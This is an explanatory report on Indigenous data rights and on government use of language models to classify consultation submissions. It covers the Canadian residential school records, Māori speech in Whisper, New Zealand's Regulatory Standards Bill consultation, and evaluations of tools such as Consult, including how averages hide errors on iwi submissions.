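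Part of the judgment deals with what happens when officials' statements conflict with a law or contract. According to a guide for claimants, the government kept such information in the National Archives for 30 years, and only the National Archivist could destroy government records. Robert Sharpe, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, thought this was decisive because nobody running the process could promise that Canadian law would not apply. The Supreme Court gave the guide no weight because its privacy wording apparently came from an older scheme and the guide included a warning that the settlement took precedence.

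The Supreme Court also explained why ordinary privacy law would not have adequately protected the survivors. Canada's Privacy Act stops protecting personal information 20 years after a person's death, and it permits disclosure for research or statistics at any time. It might also have let an alleged abuser ask to see what a survivor had said about him. These gaps are relevant to any government that responds to Indigenous concerns about data by promising to comply with privacy law.

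The ruling is a limited precedent because the judges were interpreting one agreement and did not hold that Indigenous peoples have a general right to control what they tell the state. The control they recognised belongs to individuals, whereas OCAP gives it to the First Nation as a whole.

### What happened after the ruling

The files are due to be destroyed on 19 September 2027, 15 years after the last day for making a claim. McLeod (2026), in *Almost too much to contemplate*, reports that a private company will destroy them. Walker (2026), in *Feds launch new IAP notice program*, found that only 109 of more than 38,000 survivors had chosen to preserve their records.

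That number is hard to interpret because many survivors may want the files gone, as the Supreme Court expected, but many may not know that they have a choice. Psychologists and Indigenous experts had recommended meetings in communities, but Perell rejected the idea in 2018 because attending one could reveal who had made a claim. The notice programme relied on four months of advertising in 2019, information packages sent to 1,200 communities, and a website. According to court documents described in *Only 34 Survivors received letters about Residential School record destruction* (Walker, 2026), the only survivors who got a letter were 34 people living outside Canada. One survivor told Walker that he knew about the deadline but wasn't sure how to keep his file.

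In November 2026 the federal government announced a second campaign, again without contacting survivors directly. The National Centre says nobody consulted it about the plan, and that talking to survivors face to face works better.

Windspeaker's *survivors can choose keep or destroy residential school adjudication records* explained that only the claimant may decide whether to keep a file, so the process will destroy the files of survivors who have died. The Supreme Court acknowledged that some of them might have wanted to preserve their records, but judged destroying the records a lesser injustice than disclosing records that most people had expected to stay private.

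The Assembly of First Nations may reverse its position on destroying the records. It supported "outright destruction" in 2014 and told the Supreme Court in 2017 that keeping the records was not crucial. *Resolution calls for AFN to reverse position in IAP court case* (Walker, 2026) describes a draft resolution for the chiefs' assembly that opens on 6 December 2026. Chief Rosanne Casimir of Tk'emlúps te Secwépemc, a First Nation in British Columbia, is asking the chiefs to withdraw the Assembly's support for destruction and press for a delay. She also wants independent reviewers to search the testimony for information about children who died or disappeared at the schools. The resolution needs 60% of the votes to pass.

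Casimir's proposal would use the testimony for a new purpose without asking each survivor, though many survivors would probably support that purpose. It is easier to sympathise with than the blood studies, but it conflicts with the same promise. A survivor, a family looking for a missing child and a national organisation can all have a serious claim on the same file, and they may want opposite things done with it.

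### Language recordings and books

AI developers have collected Indigenous material on a much larger scale, usually by copying it from the internet. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, on about 680,000 hours of audio. OpenAI's paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, lists 1,381 hours of Māori speech. The true figure may be lower, because software sorted the recordings by language, and the developers found that it had labelled a lot of English audio as Welsh.

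In a 2023 article, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, objected that OpenAI had not sought the agreement of the people whose language it was using. In 2018, Te Hiku had collected recordings for its own speech recognition software by asking Māori speakers to read phrases aloud. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that about 2,500 people recorded roughly 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku kept the recordings and restricts their use to projects that benefit Māori.

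People who spoke on a radio programme agreed to a broadcast, and they had no way to find out that a developer had copied it. OpenAI could answer that the recordings were public and that a free tool that recognises te reo helps learners, which it does if it works well. Developers trained text models such as ChatGPT on te reo in much the same way, using pages they copied off the web.

The developers of some language models also used pirated books. In 2023 Alex Reisner of The Atlantic identified about 183,000 titles in Books3, a collection Meta had used to train its first LLaMA model. No author had given permission, and an Indigenous author in such a collection has the same copyright claim as any other. But if a novelist retells a story that belongs to her hapū, copyright gives the hapū no say over a model trained on the text, though they may have agreed to a printed book under her name.

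There is less evidence of harm here than in the blood cases. Developers clearly took the material without asking, but nobody has linked a particular injury suffered by a community to a particular recording or book.

### What carries over to submissions

When officials read a submission, classify it and summarise it for a minister, they are doing what the sender asked for, unlike in any of the older cases. The Havasupai would have had no complaint about consent if the researchers had studied only diabetes, however badly. Likewise, a poor summary of an iwi's submission is a serious failure, but of accuracy rather than consent.

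Sending the text to an outside company is closer to what happened to the Nuu-chah-nulth. Most ministries already keep their email on a technology company's servers, and few submitters would regard that as a betrayal. The problem arises when the company may keep the text, pass it on or use it for its own purposes, because the iwi then cannot know how many copies exist or whom to ask for their return. A ministry can rely on its supplier's assurances about retention and training, but Ward also made a promise in his consent form, and the donors could not check whether he was keeping it.

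Governments have to preserve their records, so keeping submissions is normal, but reusing them for a new question resembles the Havasupai case. Suppose a ministry ran ten years of submissions through a model to find inconsistencies in how an iwi had described its boundaries, then used the results against the iwi in a land claim. The documents might all be public, and an official with enough time could have done the same search by hand, though a model makes it quick enough to be worth trying. But the iwi wrote the submissions to protect a river or oppose a road, and the finding would harm the whole group, including members who never made a submission.

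Training an AI model on Indigenous submissions would be the closest parallel to the older cases. There is no public evidence that any government or supplier has deliberately done this, or that an AI company has copied submissions from a parliament's website for training, though one could. The harm would be harder to put right than in the blood studies, because the universities could at least return the vials.

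The residential school case also shows that when few people hear about a choice, the default applies to nearly everyone, as it has to all but 109 survivors. The same could happen if a ministry lets submitters opt out of AI processing or tick a box to have their text deleted afterwards. If only the submitter can choose, the choice also ends when they die. An elder who describes a burial ground in a submission may die years before anyone thinks of a new use for the text, so the ministry should ask her at the start who may decide after her death, whether that is her family, her hapū or nobody.

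## What did New Zealand ministries do with Māori submissions they ran through AI?

The best documented case is the consultation on the Regulatory Standards Bill. The Ministry for Regulation used a language model to label submissions as supporting the bill, opposing it or unclear, while its staff read those they had identified as coming from iwi and hapū. Much of this is public only because New Zealanders requested the prompts, emails and staff's working rules under the Official Information Act, the country's freedom of information law.

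### The bill and the contractor

David Seymour, the Minister for Regulation, proposed a law that would set out principles for good regulation, create a board to assess laws against them and strengthen the Ministry for Regulation's oversight of other departments. None of the principles dealt with the Treaty. The consultation ran for eight weeks from 19 November 2024, through the summer holidays. According to the ministry's *Summary of Submissions* (2025), the consultation drew 22,821 submissions, 16,101 of them by email and 6,720 through an online form. Individuals sent 22,340, organisations 367, and iwi or hapū 114. The ministry classed another 107 Māori groups as organisations, so its figures for iwi and hapū cover only about half of the submissions from Māori groups.

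On 29 January 2025, about two weeks after the consultation closed, officials told Seymour that they were considering AI tools from PublicVoice, a research company, and he was supportive. That day, a chief advisor wrote that the privacy side sounded "very low risk", according to emails the Ministry for Regulation (2025) later released. The next afternoon, the advisor sent PublicVoice eight questions about AI training, deletion, the countries where the AI would process the data, who would have access, and how PublicVoice would write its prompts and handle the model's errors.

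PublicVoice replied the following morning. It promised that nobody would use the submissions to train AI models and that it would destroy them when the job ended. Processing would take place in New Zealand, the European Union or the United States, and at most three staff, all in New Zealand, would have access. Its analysts would review the model's output and keep a record of each step. The ministry approved the arrangement that afternoon, less than 21 hours after sending its questions. None of the questions had been about Māori data, te reo Māori or knowledge that an iwi might restrict.

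In reply to later questions from two members of the public, the Ministry for Regulation (2025) confirmed on 19 August 2025 that the submissions had been processed both inside and outside New Zealand. The AI tools had analysed the personal information in them, and PublicVoice had made no commitment to redact any of it. The ministry had no standalone privacy impact assessment, a document that sets out what could go wrong with personal information and how the agency will prevent it. Officials said they had considered privacy by seeking PublicVoice's assurances.

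When asked what consideration it had given to Indigenous data, the ministry wrote that it had handled submissions from Māori "with care and integrity, consistent with the approach taken for all submissions". The only specific measures it described were for submissions in te reo Māori. Staff kept a record of them, PublicVoice ran a script to find any that staff had missed, and the Department of Internal Affairs translated them.

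Treating everyone alike is a reasonable rule for phone numbers and home addresses, because all submitters have the same interest in keeping those private. It does not protect information that only some submitters hold, such as the location of a burial ground. The process the ministry described has no step for finding such information before the text goes to a model. Few iwi probably had reason to include it in a submission about how Parliament makes laws, so there may well have been no harm. The same process would be much riskier in a consultation about a river or a road.

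### Did anyone train a model on the submissions?

PublicVoice's promise not to train AI models on the submissions is hard to reconcile with the ministry's description of the method. The published methodology lists "fine-tuned language models" among the tools for classifying stance and submitter type, and staff also wrote in their rules that they "fine tuned" the model until its labels matched theirs. In the usual technical sense, fine-tuning means adjusting a model's weights on examples, which is a form of training.

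The ministry may only have meant that people kept rewriting the instructions. The prompts it released look as if they were written that way, with one exception after another added to the original rules. If so, nobody trained a model and the promise was kept. But if PublicVoice did adjust a model's weights on labelled submissions, the model learned from them, even if only for this job, and deleting that model would matter as much as deleting the text. The ministry's answers don't show which happened.

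The documents also don't identify the language model PublicVoice used. When someone asked which one it was, the Ministry for Regulation (2025) refused that part of the request, saying the information was already public, and pointed to the methodology. The methodology names two programming languages and a statistics package but no language model. In the emails, PublicVoice listed MAXQDA, another company's text analysis program that it resells, as one of the AI tools it used. An iwi could not find out from these documents which firm's computers had processed its submission.

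### How people and software produced the labels

To classify each submission's stance, the ministry drew up a decision chart, PublicVoice turned it into prompts, and the model gave every submission a first label of support, partial support, oppose or unclear. Staff then checked some of the labels, and where a person had coded a submission, that person's label replaced the model's.

Staff checked the online forms more thoroughly than the emails. They coded all 567 online submissions that the model had put anywhere other than "oppose", along with a sample of 100 that it had marked "oppose". Two people did this separately and mostly agreed. For the emails, staff coded a random sample of 197, weighted towards those not marked "oppose", and revised the model's set-up until its labels closely matched theirs. They still agreed with its "partial support" label only about half the time and would have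 called the rest unclear, so they coded all the emails with that label by hand.

As a result, staff assigned most of the "unclear" labels on the online forms, while the model assigned most of those on the emails. The ministry published the labels by type of submitter but did not separate online forms from emails, so people outside the ministry cannot tell how many of the labels on iwi and hapū submissions a person had checked.

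The 197 emails are also a weak test of how the model handled submissions from iwi and hapū. Even if all 114 of their submissions had arrived by email, a random sample of that size would have included one or two, and the extra weight on unusual emails might have raised that to a handful. A close match across the whole sample is good evidence that the model handled typical emails as staff would have, but most of those were short messages from individuals opposing the bill. It is hardly any evidence of how the model would handle a twenty-page argument from a hapū. Staff also judged the model by the ministry's own chart, so where the chart suited a submission badly, the staff's and model's results could match and both be wrong.

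### The prompts

The ministry released two prompts, both for submissions made through the online form, which accounted for 29% of the total. The first defines each label and gives examples. "Oppose" has the longest list, with about twenty rules, many of them clearly added to correct the model's mistakes. Some would have helped Māori submitters. For example, the model was to choose "oppose" if a submission rejected the bill because it dishonoured Te Tiriti, or criticised it for putting individual property rights ahead of Māori rights.

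The model was to label submitters "Unclear" if they "disagree with aspects of the Bill but don't explicitly oppose it entirely", according to a note at the end.

Suppose a hapū wrote only that the proposed principles ignored Te Tiriti and that the new board would have no Māori members. Under the note, this submission is "unclear" because it disagrees with aspects of the bill without opposing all of it. But the prompt also told the model to count a submission as "oppose" if it explicitly rejected "key components" of the bill, and the principles and the board were the bill's main components. The prompt has no rule for choosing between the two labels. The second prompt, which deals mainly with a yes-or-no question on the form, ends its list of points by telling the model to default to "unclear" when uncertain.

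The labels also included one for partial support, which covered submitters who liked the bill but wanted changes. There was no equivalent for submitters who disliked most of the bill but did not call for its withdrawal, so they were grouped with people who had contradicted themselves or left most of the form blank. Organisations that deal with the Crown year after year often write this kind of submission, going through a proposal clause by clause and objecting to parts of it while keeping the relationship open for the next consultation.

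One rule treated a submission as opposition if it supported the submissions of Jane Kelsey or Jonathan Boston, academics who criticised the bill, or the Public Service Association, a trade union. The list did not include any iwi or Māori organisation, so a hapū's statement that "we support our iwi's submission" fell under a vaguer rule about "known Bill opponents", which would work only if the model had information about the iwi's position.

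These were prompts for the online form. The ministry released none for emails, though the same decision chart governed both.

### What staff read for themselves

After someone accused it of disregarding short submissions from individuals, the Ministry for Regulation (2025) replied that it had analysed every submission and was confident it had captured the full range of views. Staff read 939 submissions in full and tagged their themes by hand. These were submissions of any length from organisations, iwi and hapū, and submissions from individuals longer than 10,000 characters (about 1,600 words). They made up 4.1% of submissions but 34.4% of the text. Another 605 submissions met the same conditions but reused text from someone else's submission, so staff grouped them to treat them consistently.

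The Ministry for Regulation said that it had handled Māori submissions like all the others, but it gave iwi and hapū submissions more human analysis. Staff put all 114 of them in the set for human analysis, compared with about 2% of individuals' submissions, excluding copies. The ministry told the same requester that it had chosen submissions likely to contain more detailed feedback, and it did not mention the Crown's relationship with its treaty partner. It added that staff had read every email sent to the consultation inbox, though they did so to separate submissions from queries and information requests.

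Reading the submissions visibly changed what the minister received. In March 2025 the Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025), a briefing to Seymour with the full summary attached, reported that about 65% of all submissions had raised the Treaty. It had a section on Māori rights and interests, with separate passages on Māori authority, the lack of consultation with Māori, and the risk that the bill would override Treaty settlements, the agreements in which the Crown makes redress to particular iwi for past wrongs. It kept the phrase *tino rangatiratanga* in Māori and did not fold the argument about who has the right to govern into a general category.

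The summary attributes almost every point to "submitters" without identifying them. A warning that the bill would undercut a settlement means something different from an iwi whose settlement is at stake than from a law student, and Seymour could not tell from the summary which of them had written it. An early draft from February noted strong concerns "from Māori and the public generally" about the missing Treaty provision, but the corresponding sentence in the March version refers only to submitters.

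The Ministry for Regulation's February briefing, *Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025), gave Seymour the model's first totals. By then staff had read 377 of the roughly 1,000 longer or collective submissions, and the Department of Internal Affairs was still translating those in te reo Māori. Because Seymour wanted Cabinet decisions by April, officials promised advice "in the next few days" on how to proceed. The model's count was ready in time for that advice, but staff had not finished much of the careful reading. The officials did tell Seymour how far they had got and that the draft might change.

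### The 25 "unclear" iwi and hapū

The published labels differ noticeably by type of submitter.

| Submitter | Total | Oppose | Support or partly support | Unclear | Share unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 22,340 | 19,718 | 56 | 2,566 | 11.5% |
| Organisations | 367 | 301 | 20 | 46 | 12.5% |
| Iwi and hapū | 114 | 89 | 0 | 25 | 21.9% |

Of the 114 iwi and hapū submissions, 25 were labelled "unclear", compared with about 13 if the rate had been the same as for individuals. A two-proportion z-test is a standard way to check whether chance could explain such a gap. It divides the difference between the two rates by the amount that difference would typically vary if the underlying rates were the same. Across both groups, 11.54% of submissions were unclear, so the typical variation is the square root of 0.1154 × 0.8846 × (1/114 + 1/22,340), or about 0.030. The difference between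 the rates is 0.104, so z is about 3.5. If the underlying rates were the same, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 2,000 times. An exact calculation, which is better suited to a group as small as 114, puts the chance of 25 or more unclear labels at about one in 1,000.

That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the test assumes that the submissions are independent, and they are not, because many came from templates. The Ministry for Regulation (2025) released eight templates it had found in circulation, one of which is a list of a hundred sentences criticising the bill on Treaty grounds. The sentences describe the bill as undermining, threatening or breaching something, and none contains the word "oppose". If several hapū used this list, one quirk in how the model handled it would count several times.

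Ministry staff analysed 100 iwi and hapū submissions individually, so the other 14 must be among the 605 that reused text. How those 14 were labelled affects the gap between iwi and hapū submissions and those from individuals. If none of the 14 was unclear, 25% of the remaining 100 were, and the gap is wider than it looked. If all 14 were unclear, only 11% of the remaining 100 were, the same rate as for individuals, and there is no gap. The second case is extreme because it requires all 14 copied submissions to have had the same label, but the published data do not rule it out.

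Campaign templates may also have lowered the unclear rate for individuals by giving many of them a clear first sentence. Two of the eight templates begin with "I oppose", which a model can hardly misread. Organisations make a fairer comparison because, like iwi, they tend to write their own detailed and qualified arguments. The gap between iwi and organisations has a z-score of about 2.5, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly once in 70 tries. This evidence is weaker, but it suggests that writing style doesn't account for the whole difference.

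Some of the 25 may have taken no side. An iwi might decline to give a verdict on a bill because it objects to the Crown having drafted it without Māori, or might answer only the questions that affect its settlement. In those cases "unclear" is accurate but incomplete. The March briefing supports a mixed explanation. It reported that 22% of iwi and hapū had given no clear view of the bill overall, but that many of them had raised issues with specific aspects, which is very close to the situation described in the prompt's last note.

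The most likely cause is therefore the label itself, whether a person or the model applied it. No other label fit submissions that objected to parts of the bill, and iwi and hapū seem to have sent more of these. Someone could test this by rereading the 25 submissions, which would take a day or two, or by asking the senders whether they had opposed the bill. The staff's rules include no step in which people who had read an iwi's submission for its themes corrected its stance label, although the ministry says it cross-checked the two analyses.

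Relabelling the 25 submissions would not have changed the headline figure of 88% opposed. Among submissions with a clear stance, all of the iwi and hapū opposed the bill, as did 99.7% of individuals. But the published table makes iwi and hapū look less opposed than the general public, at 78% compared with 88%, to a bill that many of them criticised for leaving out the Treaty. A minister could have accurately quoted that comparison to play down Māori opposition.

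### Who counts, and how many times

The ministry counted a submission with several signatures as one submission, but counted template submissions individually if they appeared to come from real people. Under these rules, 500 members of a hapū who agreed on a text and all signed it would count once, but they would count 500 times if each emailed a paragraph copied from Facebook. Each rule makes sense on its own, because officials cannot easily verify signatures and should not discard a message for being unoriginal, but together the rules favour people who submit separately over groups that submit jointly.

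Another choice affected which submissions counted as collective. People who used the online form stated whether they were writing for themselves, for an organisation or for an iwi or hapū. The model classified emailed submissions, and a person checked the result only when it was something other than "individual" or the model could not classify the submission. Staff therefore had no routine way to catch a hapū that the model had misclassified as an individual, such as one whose chair wrote in the first person from a private email address.

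Errors of that kind can only lower the count of iwi and hapū. A hapū mislabelled as an individual also lost its automatic place in the set that staff analysed, unless its submission ran to more than 10,000 characters. Nobody knows how many hapū, if any, this happened to. Checking in both directions would have meant looking again at up to 16,000 emails, but a search for words such as "hapū", "iwi", "marae" (a community's meeting place) and "on behalf of" would have cut that to a manageable number.

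### Bots, the select committee and the vote

A member of the public asked the ministry for its evidence that "bots" had created 99.5% of the submissions, a claim the requester attributed to Seymour. The ministry replied that it held no such information. In its February briefing, it had told Seymour that a first analysis of email addresses found no sign of spam bots. The claim also fails because it would leave only 114 genuine submissions. Iwi and hapū alone made that many, so bots would have had to create every submission from businesses, councils and private citizens.

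The dispute over AI was about trust as much as accuracy. Opposition MP Duncan Webb wrote that under this government real people made submissions and computers read them, but told RNZ that the concern was how officials used AI, not AI itself. Eddie Clark, the public law lecturer who defended having people read submissions, argued that regular use of AI would damage confidence in the democratic process. Clark also blamed the timetable for the huge number of select committee submissions, because people see the committee as their only real chance to comment when a ministry consults over the summer holidays.

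The bill then went to Parliament's Finance and Expenditure Committee, which called for its own submissions. The ministry's report for the committee summarised 1,317 submissions considered "substantive" because they contained detail or unique arguments. At the consultation stage, by contrast, an iwi's submission qualified because it came from an iwi. Under the later test, as described, a two-paragraph letter from a hapū endorsing its iwi's position might not have qualified.

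In November 2025 the Ministry for Regulation (2025) released the names of all 1,317 submitters in reply to an information request. The submitters include many iwi and hapū bodies, among them Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei Trust, Ngāti Kahungunu Iwi Incorporated and Muaūpoko Tribal Authority. Any iwi can look for its own name, which it could not do for the earlier consultation because the ministry had removed submitters' names from its summary. The ministry's letter does not explain how officials chose the 1,317, or whether software helped them. Parliament passed the bill in November 2025.

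### The AI strategy

In July 2025 the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) published New Zealand's first national AI strategy, after seeking comments from other departments and outside groups. One of these groups was the AI Forum, a member-funded non-profit with a Māori advisory panel called Kāhui Māori Atamai Iahiko. The panel's members are experts from business, universities and the health sector, and they do not speak for iwi. Their feedback is the clearest Māori feedback on the strategy that MBIE has released.

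In its comments of 20 April 2025, the AI Forum Kāhui Māori (2025) listed fifteen gaps in the draft. One was that the draft listed a risk to Māori data sovereignty but had no concrete plans for upholding Māori control over data. The panel considered a policy on the use of Māori cultural property in AI urgent, and thought the draft's timetable, which allowed until 2026, might be too slow. It doubted that the OECD's AI principles, on which the draft relied, would adequately cover tikanga (Māori customary practice). It also wanted the text to cover Māori health equity, Māori-led research and skills programmes for iwi.

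MBIE has described its use of AI on the strategy in different ways. A note in MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) limits it to "some aspects of content ideation", meaning the generation of ideas. MBIE's web page *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand* refers to research and drafting. MBIE (2025) gave more detail in a September 2025 letter to Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher who had asked for the drafts and the feedback. Staff on the strategy team had received licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, around May 2025, and MBIE had encouraged them to start using it immediately to compare documents, summarise and rewrite.

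MBIE sent Lensen a summary of the feedback with that letter, because it considered releasing all the correspondence too much work. Lensen then asked whether AI had written the summary. MBIE (2025) replied on 31 October that staff had used Copilot to help summarise the main themes from departments and outside groups, and had checked the results against the original comments. It also released records of the Copilot sessions.

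Those records do not establish that the Māori panel's comments went into Copilot. In two sessions on 20 August 2025, an official selected part of a document and asked for a high-level summary with agency names removed. The records contain the request and Copilot's answer but not the selected text. One answer includes proposals for a Māori AI governance board, a minister for AI and measures to keep AI talent in the country, none of which was among the panel's fifteen points. Both answers mention Māori data sovereignty, which the panel had raised but other people might have raised too. Neither answer includes the panel's more distinctive points, such as health equity for Māori.

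This is weak evidence against the official having selected the panel's comments. It can't rule that out, because a short summary leaves out most of its source material. MBIE's statement that Copilot helped to summarise the feedback from outside groups points the other way, since the panel was one of those groups. Whether the official selected the comments matters because the panel had given them in confidence. MBIE got the panel's agreement before publishing them, but its letters do not mention any agreement to put them through an AI tool.

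The material put into Copilot in August could not have changed the strategy, which had come out six weeks earlier. Staff could have used Copilot on the April comments while drafting in May or June, but nothing MBIE released shows that they did. The panel's fifteen points fill less than two pages, and MBIE staff had them eleven weeks before publication. According to a presentation that month by the Māori data specialist Taiuru (2025), the published strategy cited the OECD's principles but mentioned neither Te Tiriti nor any principles of Māori data sovereignty.

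## How accurately do language models read Indigenous submissions?

Governments and universities have tested language models on real consultation responses, and the models have usually come close to human coders. But the tests in Britain and in Hamilton did not score Indigenous submissions separately, so an official who wants to know how a model would handle an iwi's submission has to infer it from the overall results.

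Testers score a model against correct answers, which they usually take from people. When a response can have several themes, they often use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines recall (the share of the correct themes that the model found) with precision (the share of the model's themes that were correct). The formula is 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision).

Suppose a reviewer gives an iwi's answer two themes, "water quality" and "who has authority over the river", and the model gives it only "water quality". Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. The F1 score doesn't reflect that the model missed the argument the iwi most wanted the minister to hear.

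### Britain's tests of Consult

The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, has published detailed tests of it. Consult draws up a list of themes from all the responses, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to each response. In two of the tests, reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and changed any ticks they disagreed with.

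In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult on the Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, which drew about 2,000 responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger test, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a consultation on reforming disability benefits. The team also tested Consult on a review of water regulation in England and Wales, and the UK government published the results in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

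| Consultation | Consult against people (F1) | People against each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The government publicised the water result in a different form. It announced that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These figures are not comparable, because when the groups chose different themes for a response, Consult was still counted as agreeing if it matched either group.

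If both figures cover the same responses, they allow a fairer comparison. The groups agreed with each other on 55% of responses. At best, Consult matched both groups on all of that 55% and one group on another 28%, so it agreed with each group 69% of the time on average (55 plus half of 28). At worst, it matched both groups on only 38% of responses and one group on all of the 45% where they disagreed, for an average of 60.5% (38 plus half of 45). Consult therefore still agreed with the groups more often than they agreed with each other, but by about 6 to 14 points instead of 28.

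Reviewers who start from the tool's answer will probably agree with it more than reviewers who start from a blank form. In the benefits test, the median reviewer spent 19 seconds on a response, which is long enough to spot an obvious mistake but perhaps not to question a plausible label. Both reviewers in a pair also started from the same ticks, which probably raised their agreement with each other.

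Consult's scores on answers sent through a campaign website, which were part of the benefits test, show how much a score can depend on the set-up. In the first round, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second round, with one reviewer per answer, it scored 0.86. A better theme list, or reviewers who accepted more of the themes Consult had ticked, are likelier explanations for the rise than the model becoming twice as good at reading. For an iwi whose members send in copies of a shared text, the uncertainty about campaign responses matters more than the headline score.

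### Arguments that are not on the list

Consult was much worse than people at identifying responses that did not fit its list of themes. In the Scottish test, Consult used "Other", the label for reasons that the list did not cover, 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given" because they could see a reason that the tool had missed.

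Some of those 793 labels did not result from errors by the tool. Reviewers told Makinson and colleagues that they sometimes chose "Other" because a response was merely negative or because they had overlooked a theme already on the list. But they also used it for new and important themes. The reviewers later recalled that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced, and were dropped when it condensed the list before labelling any responses.

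For the benefits test, the Incubator gave reviewers a "None of the above" option but did not give it to Consult. Reviewers used it for 4.5% of responses, which the Incubator reasonably took as evidence that no common theme was missing. But if only a few submitters share an iwi's argument, the themes could omit it with little effect on that percentage.

The tests also used short texts. In the benefits test, even the answers that took reviewers more than a minute averaged 70 words, and a thirty-page submission is more than a hundred times as long. In the water review, the Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses and had policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups instead of putting them through the tool. If a government did the same with submissions from iwi or First Nations, the model's accuracy would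 matter much less to those groups.

### Tests on planning submissions

Xinyu Fu's pilot with Hamilton City Council, in November 2023, is closer to the New Zealand cases. Fu's team used an early version of GPT-4 to process 1,982 submissions on a plan to allow denser housing, and compared its output with the planners' summaries and the submissions themselves. The model correctly identified the submitter's stance 81.7% of the time, the reasons 87.3% and the decisions sought 85.8%. It assigned the right topics to only 64.2% of submissions at first, but to 87.3% after the team added worked examples to the instructions. Processing took about four hours and cost $13, while the council's planners had needed three to four weeks.

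Many of the stance errors came from missing context. Some submitters wrote angrily about problems that the plan would fix, and the model labelled them as opponents. Planners who knew the proposal could see that these submitters supported it. A model could easily misread an iwi that criticises the Crown for a century of neglect and then backs a new limit on water use in the same way. The model also made summaries too general, such as by turning an objection to a specific rule on terraced houses into a comment about types of housing. Fu's team did not score submissions from Māori separately.

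Planners in Cambridge, England, tested PlanAI, a tool they had developed with the University of Liverpool, on 320 submissions to three consultations. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) reports that PlanAI summarised every submission and wrote an overview in 16 minutes, while planners took more than 18 hours to write the summaries alone. In Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Development of AI for Public Engagement and Consultations*, the planners reported no significant difference in quality between the two sets of summaries. The consultations were about local planning guidance, such as the rules for a medical research campus, and none of the results is specific to an Indigenous group.

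Another New Zealand trial is more relevant to iwi because the three ministries involved consult on matters that affect Māori directly, from schooling to fisheries. Victoria University of Wellington's *Trialling large language models to summarise responses to public consultations* describes researchers working with MBIE, the Ministry of Education and the Ministry for Primary Industries to try three language models. The university's notice of the trial gives no accuracy figures, either for Māori submissions or overall.

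### How an average hides subgroup error

Even an excellent overall score is compatible with a model getting every Indigenous submission wrong. Subgroup error is a model's error rate on one group's texts, as opposed to its average over all texts. The consultation on the Regulatory Standards Bill had 22,821 submissions, of which 114 came from iwi and hapū, or 0.5%. Overall accuracy is therefore:

0.005 × (accuracy on iwi and hapū) + 0.995 × (accuracy on everyone else)

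A model that correctly labelled 95% of iwi and hapū submissions and 95% of the others would score 95% overall. If it mislabelled all 114 iwi and hapū submissions but still got 95% of the others right, it would score 94.5%. The Scottish test of Consult had a margin of error of about one point either way on its F1 score, so a half-point change would not have stood out even in that test.

Random checks have the same problem, since the Ministry for Regulation's sample of 197 emails probably included at most a handful from iwi and hapū. Officials could instead score the 114 submissions separately, which would take little extra work if people are reading them anyway. This would have shown whether the "unclear" label on 21.9% of them was a mistake.

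The Incubator for AI made this kind of comparison for disabled people, because the benefits consultation asked respondents whether they had a disability or health condition. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for those who said yes and 0.815 for those who said no. Reviewers also chose "None of the above" at almost the same rate for the two groups. The Incubator did not report a similar check by ethnicity, so its finding of "no evidence of bias" applies only to disability.

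### Rare views and summaries

The Incubator also compared how Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes, and found that a theme's rank differed by half a place on average. It left out themes that applied to fewer than 5% of the answers to a question, since a small change in a rare theme's count can move it several places. It also said that rare themes matter less to the overall interpretation. If all 114 iwi and hapū made an argument that nobody else did, it would reach only a tenth of that threshold in a consultation the size of the one on the Regulatory Standards Bill.

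Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that summaries can miss "high signal, low frequency content", such as a warning from a minority that a policy will harm them. Suppose 5,000 people write to a council about the cost of a new ferry terminal, and one hapū writes that the chosen bay silts up every few years. A summary that ranks themes by how many people raised them will put cost first and may leave out the silt, even though it could make the project fail. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, but accept that the models could help with wider public debate.

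How often a theme appears matters for some purposes. When 300,000 people write in about a bill, a minister needs to know how many oppose it, and most of their messages repeat what others say. The disagreement is about what a consultation is for. If it is meant to measure opinion, losing a rare theme does little damage. But if it is meant to find out things that officials do not know, or to hear from a treaty partner, a ranking of common themes leaves out much of what they need.

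*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) supports Lazar and Manuali's concern about summaries. Researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary captured it. The researchers used these ratings to train a separate model to score the summaries, and found that summaries consistently under-represented minority views.

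That scoring model predicted individual people's ratings only moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect. General-purpose models did worse as judges, with correlations of no more than 0.4, so officials should be wary of using one chatbot to check another's summary. The study also concerns minority opinions, so it is less relevant to an Indigenous group's stance when most people share it, as when iwi opposed the Regulatory Standards Bill. It is more relevant to the group's reasons, which can be rare even when the stance is common.

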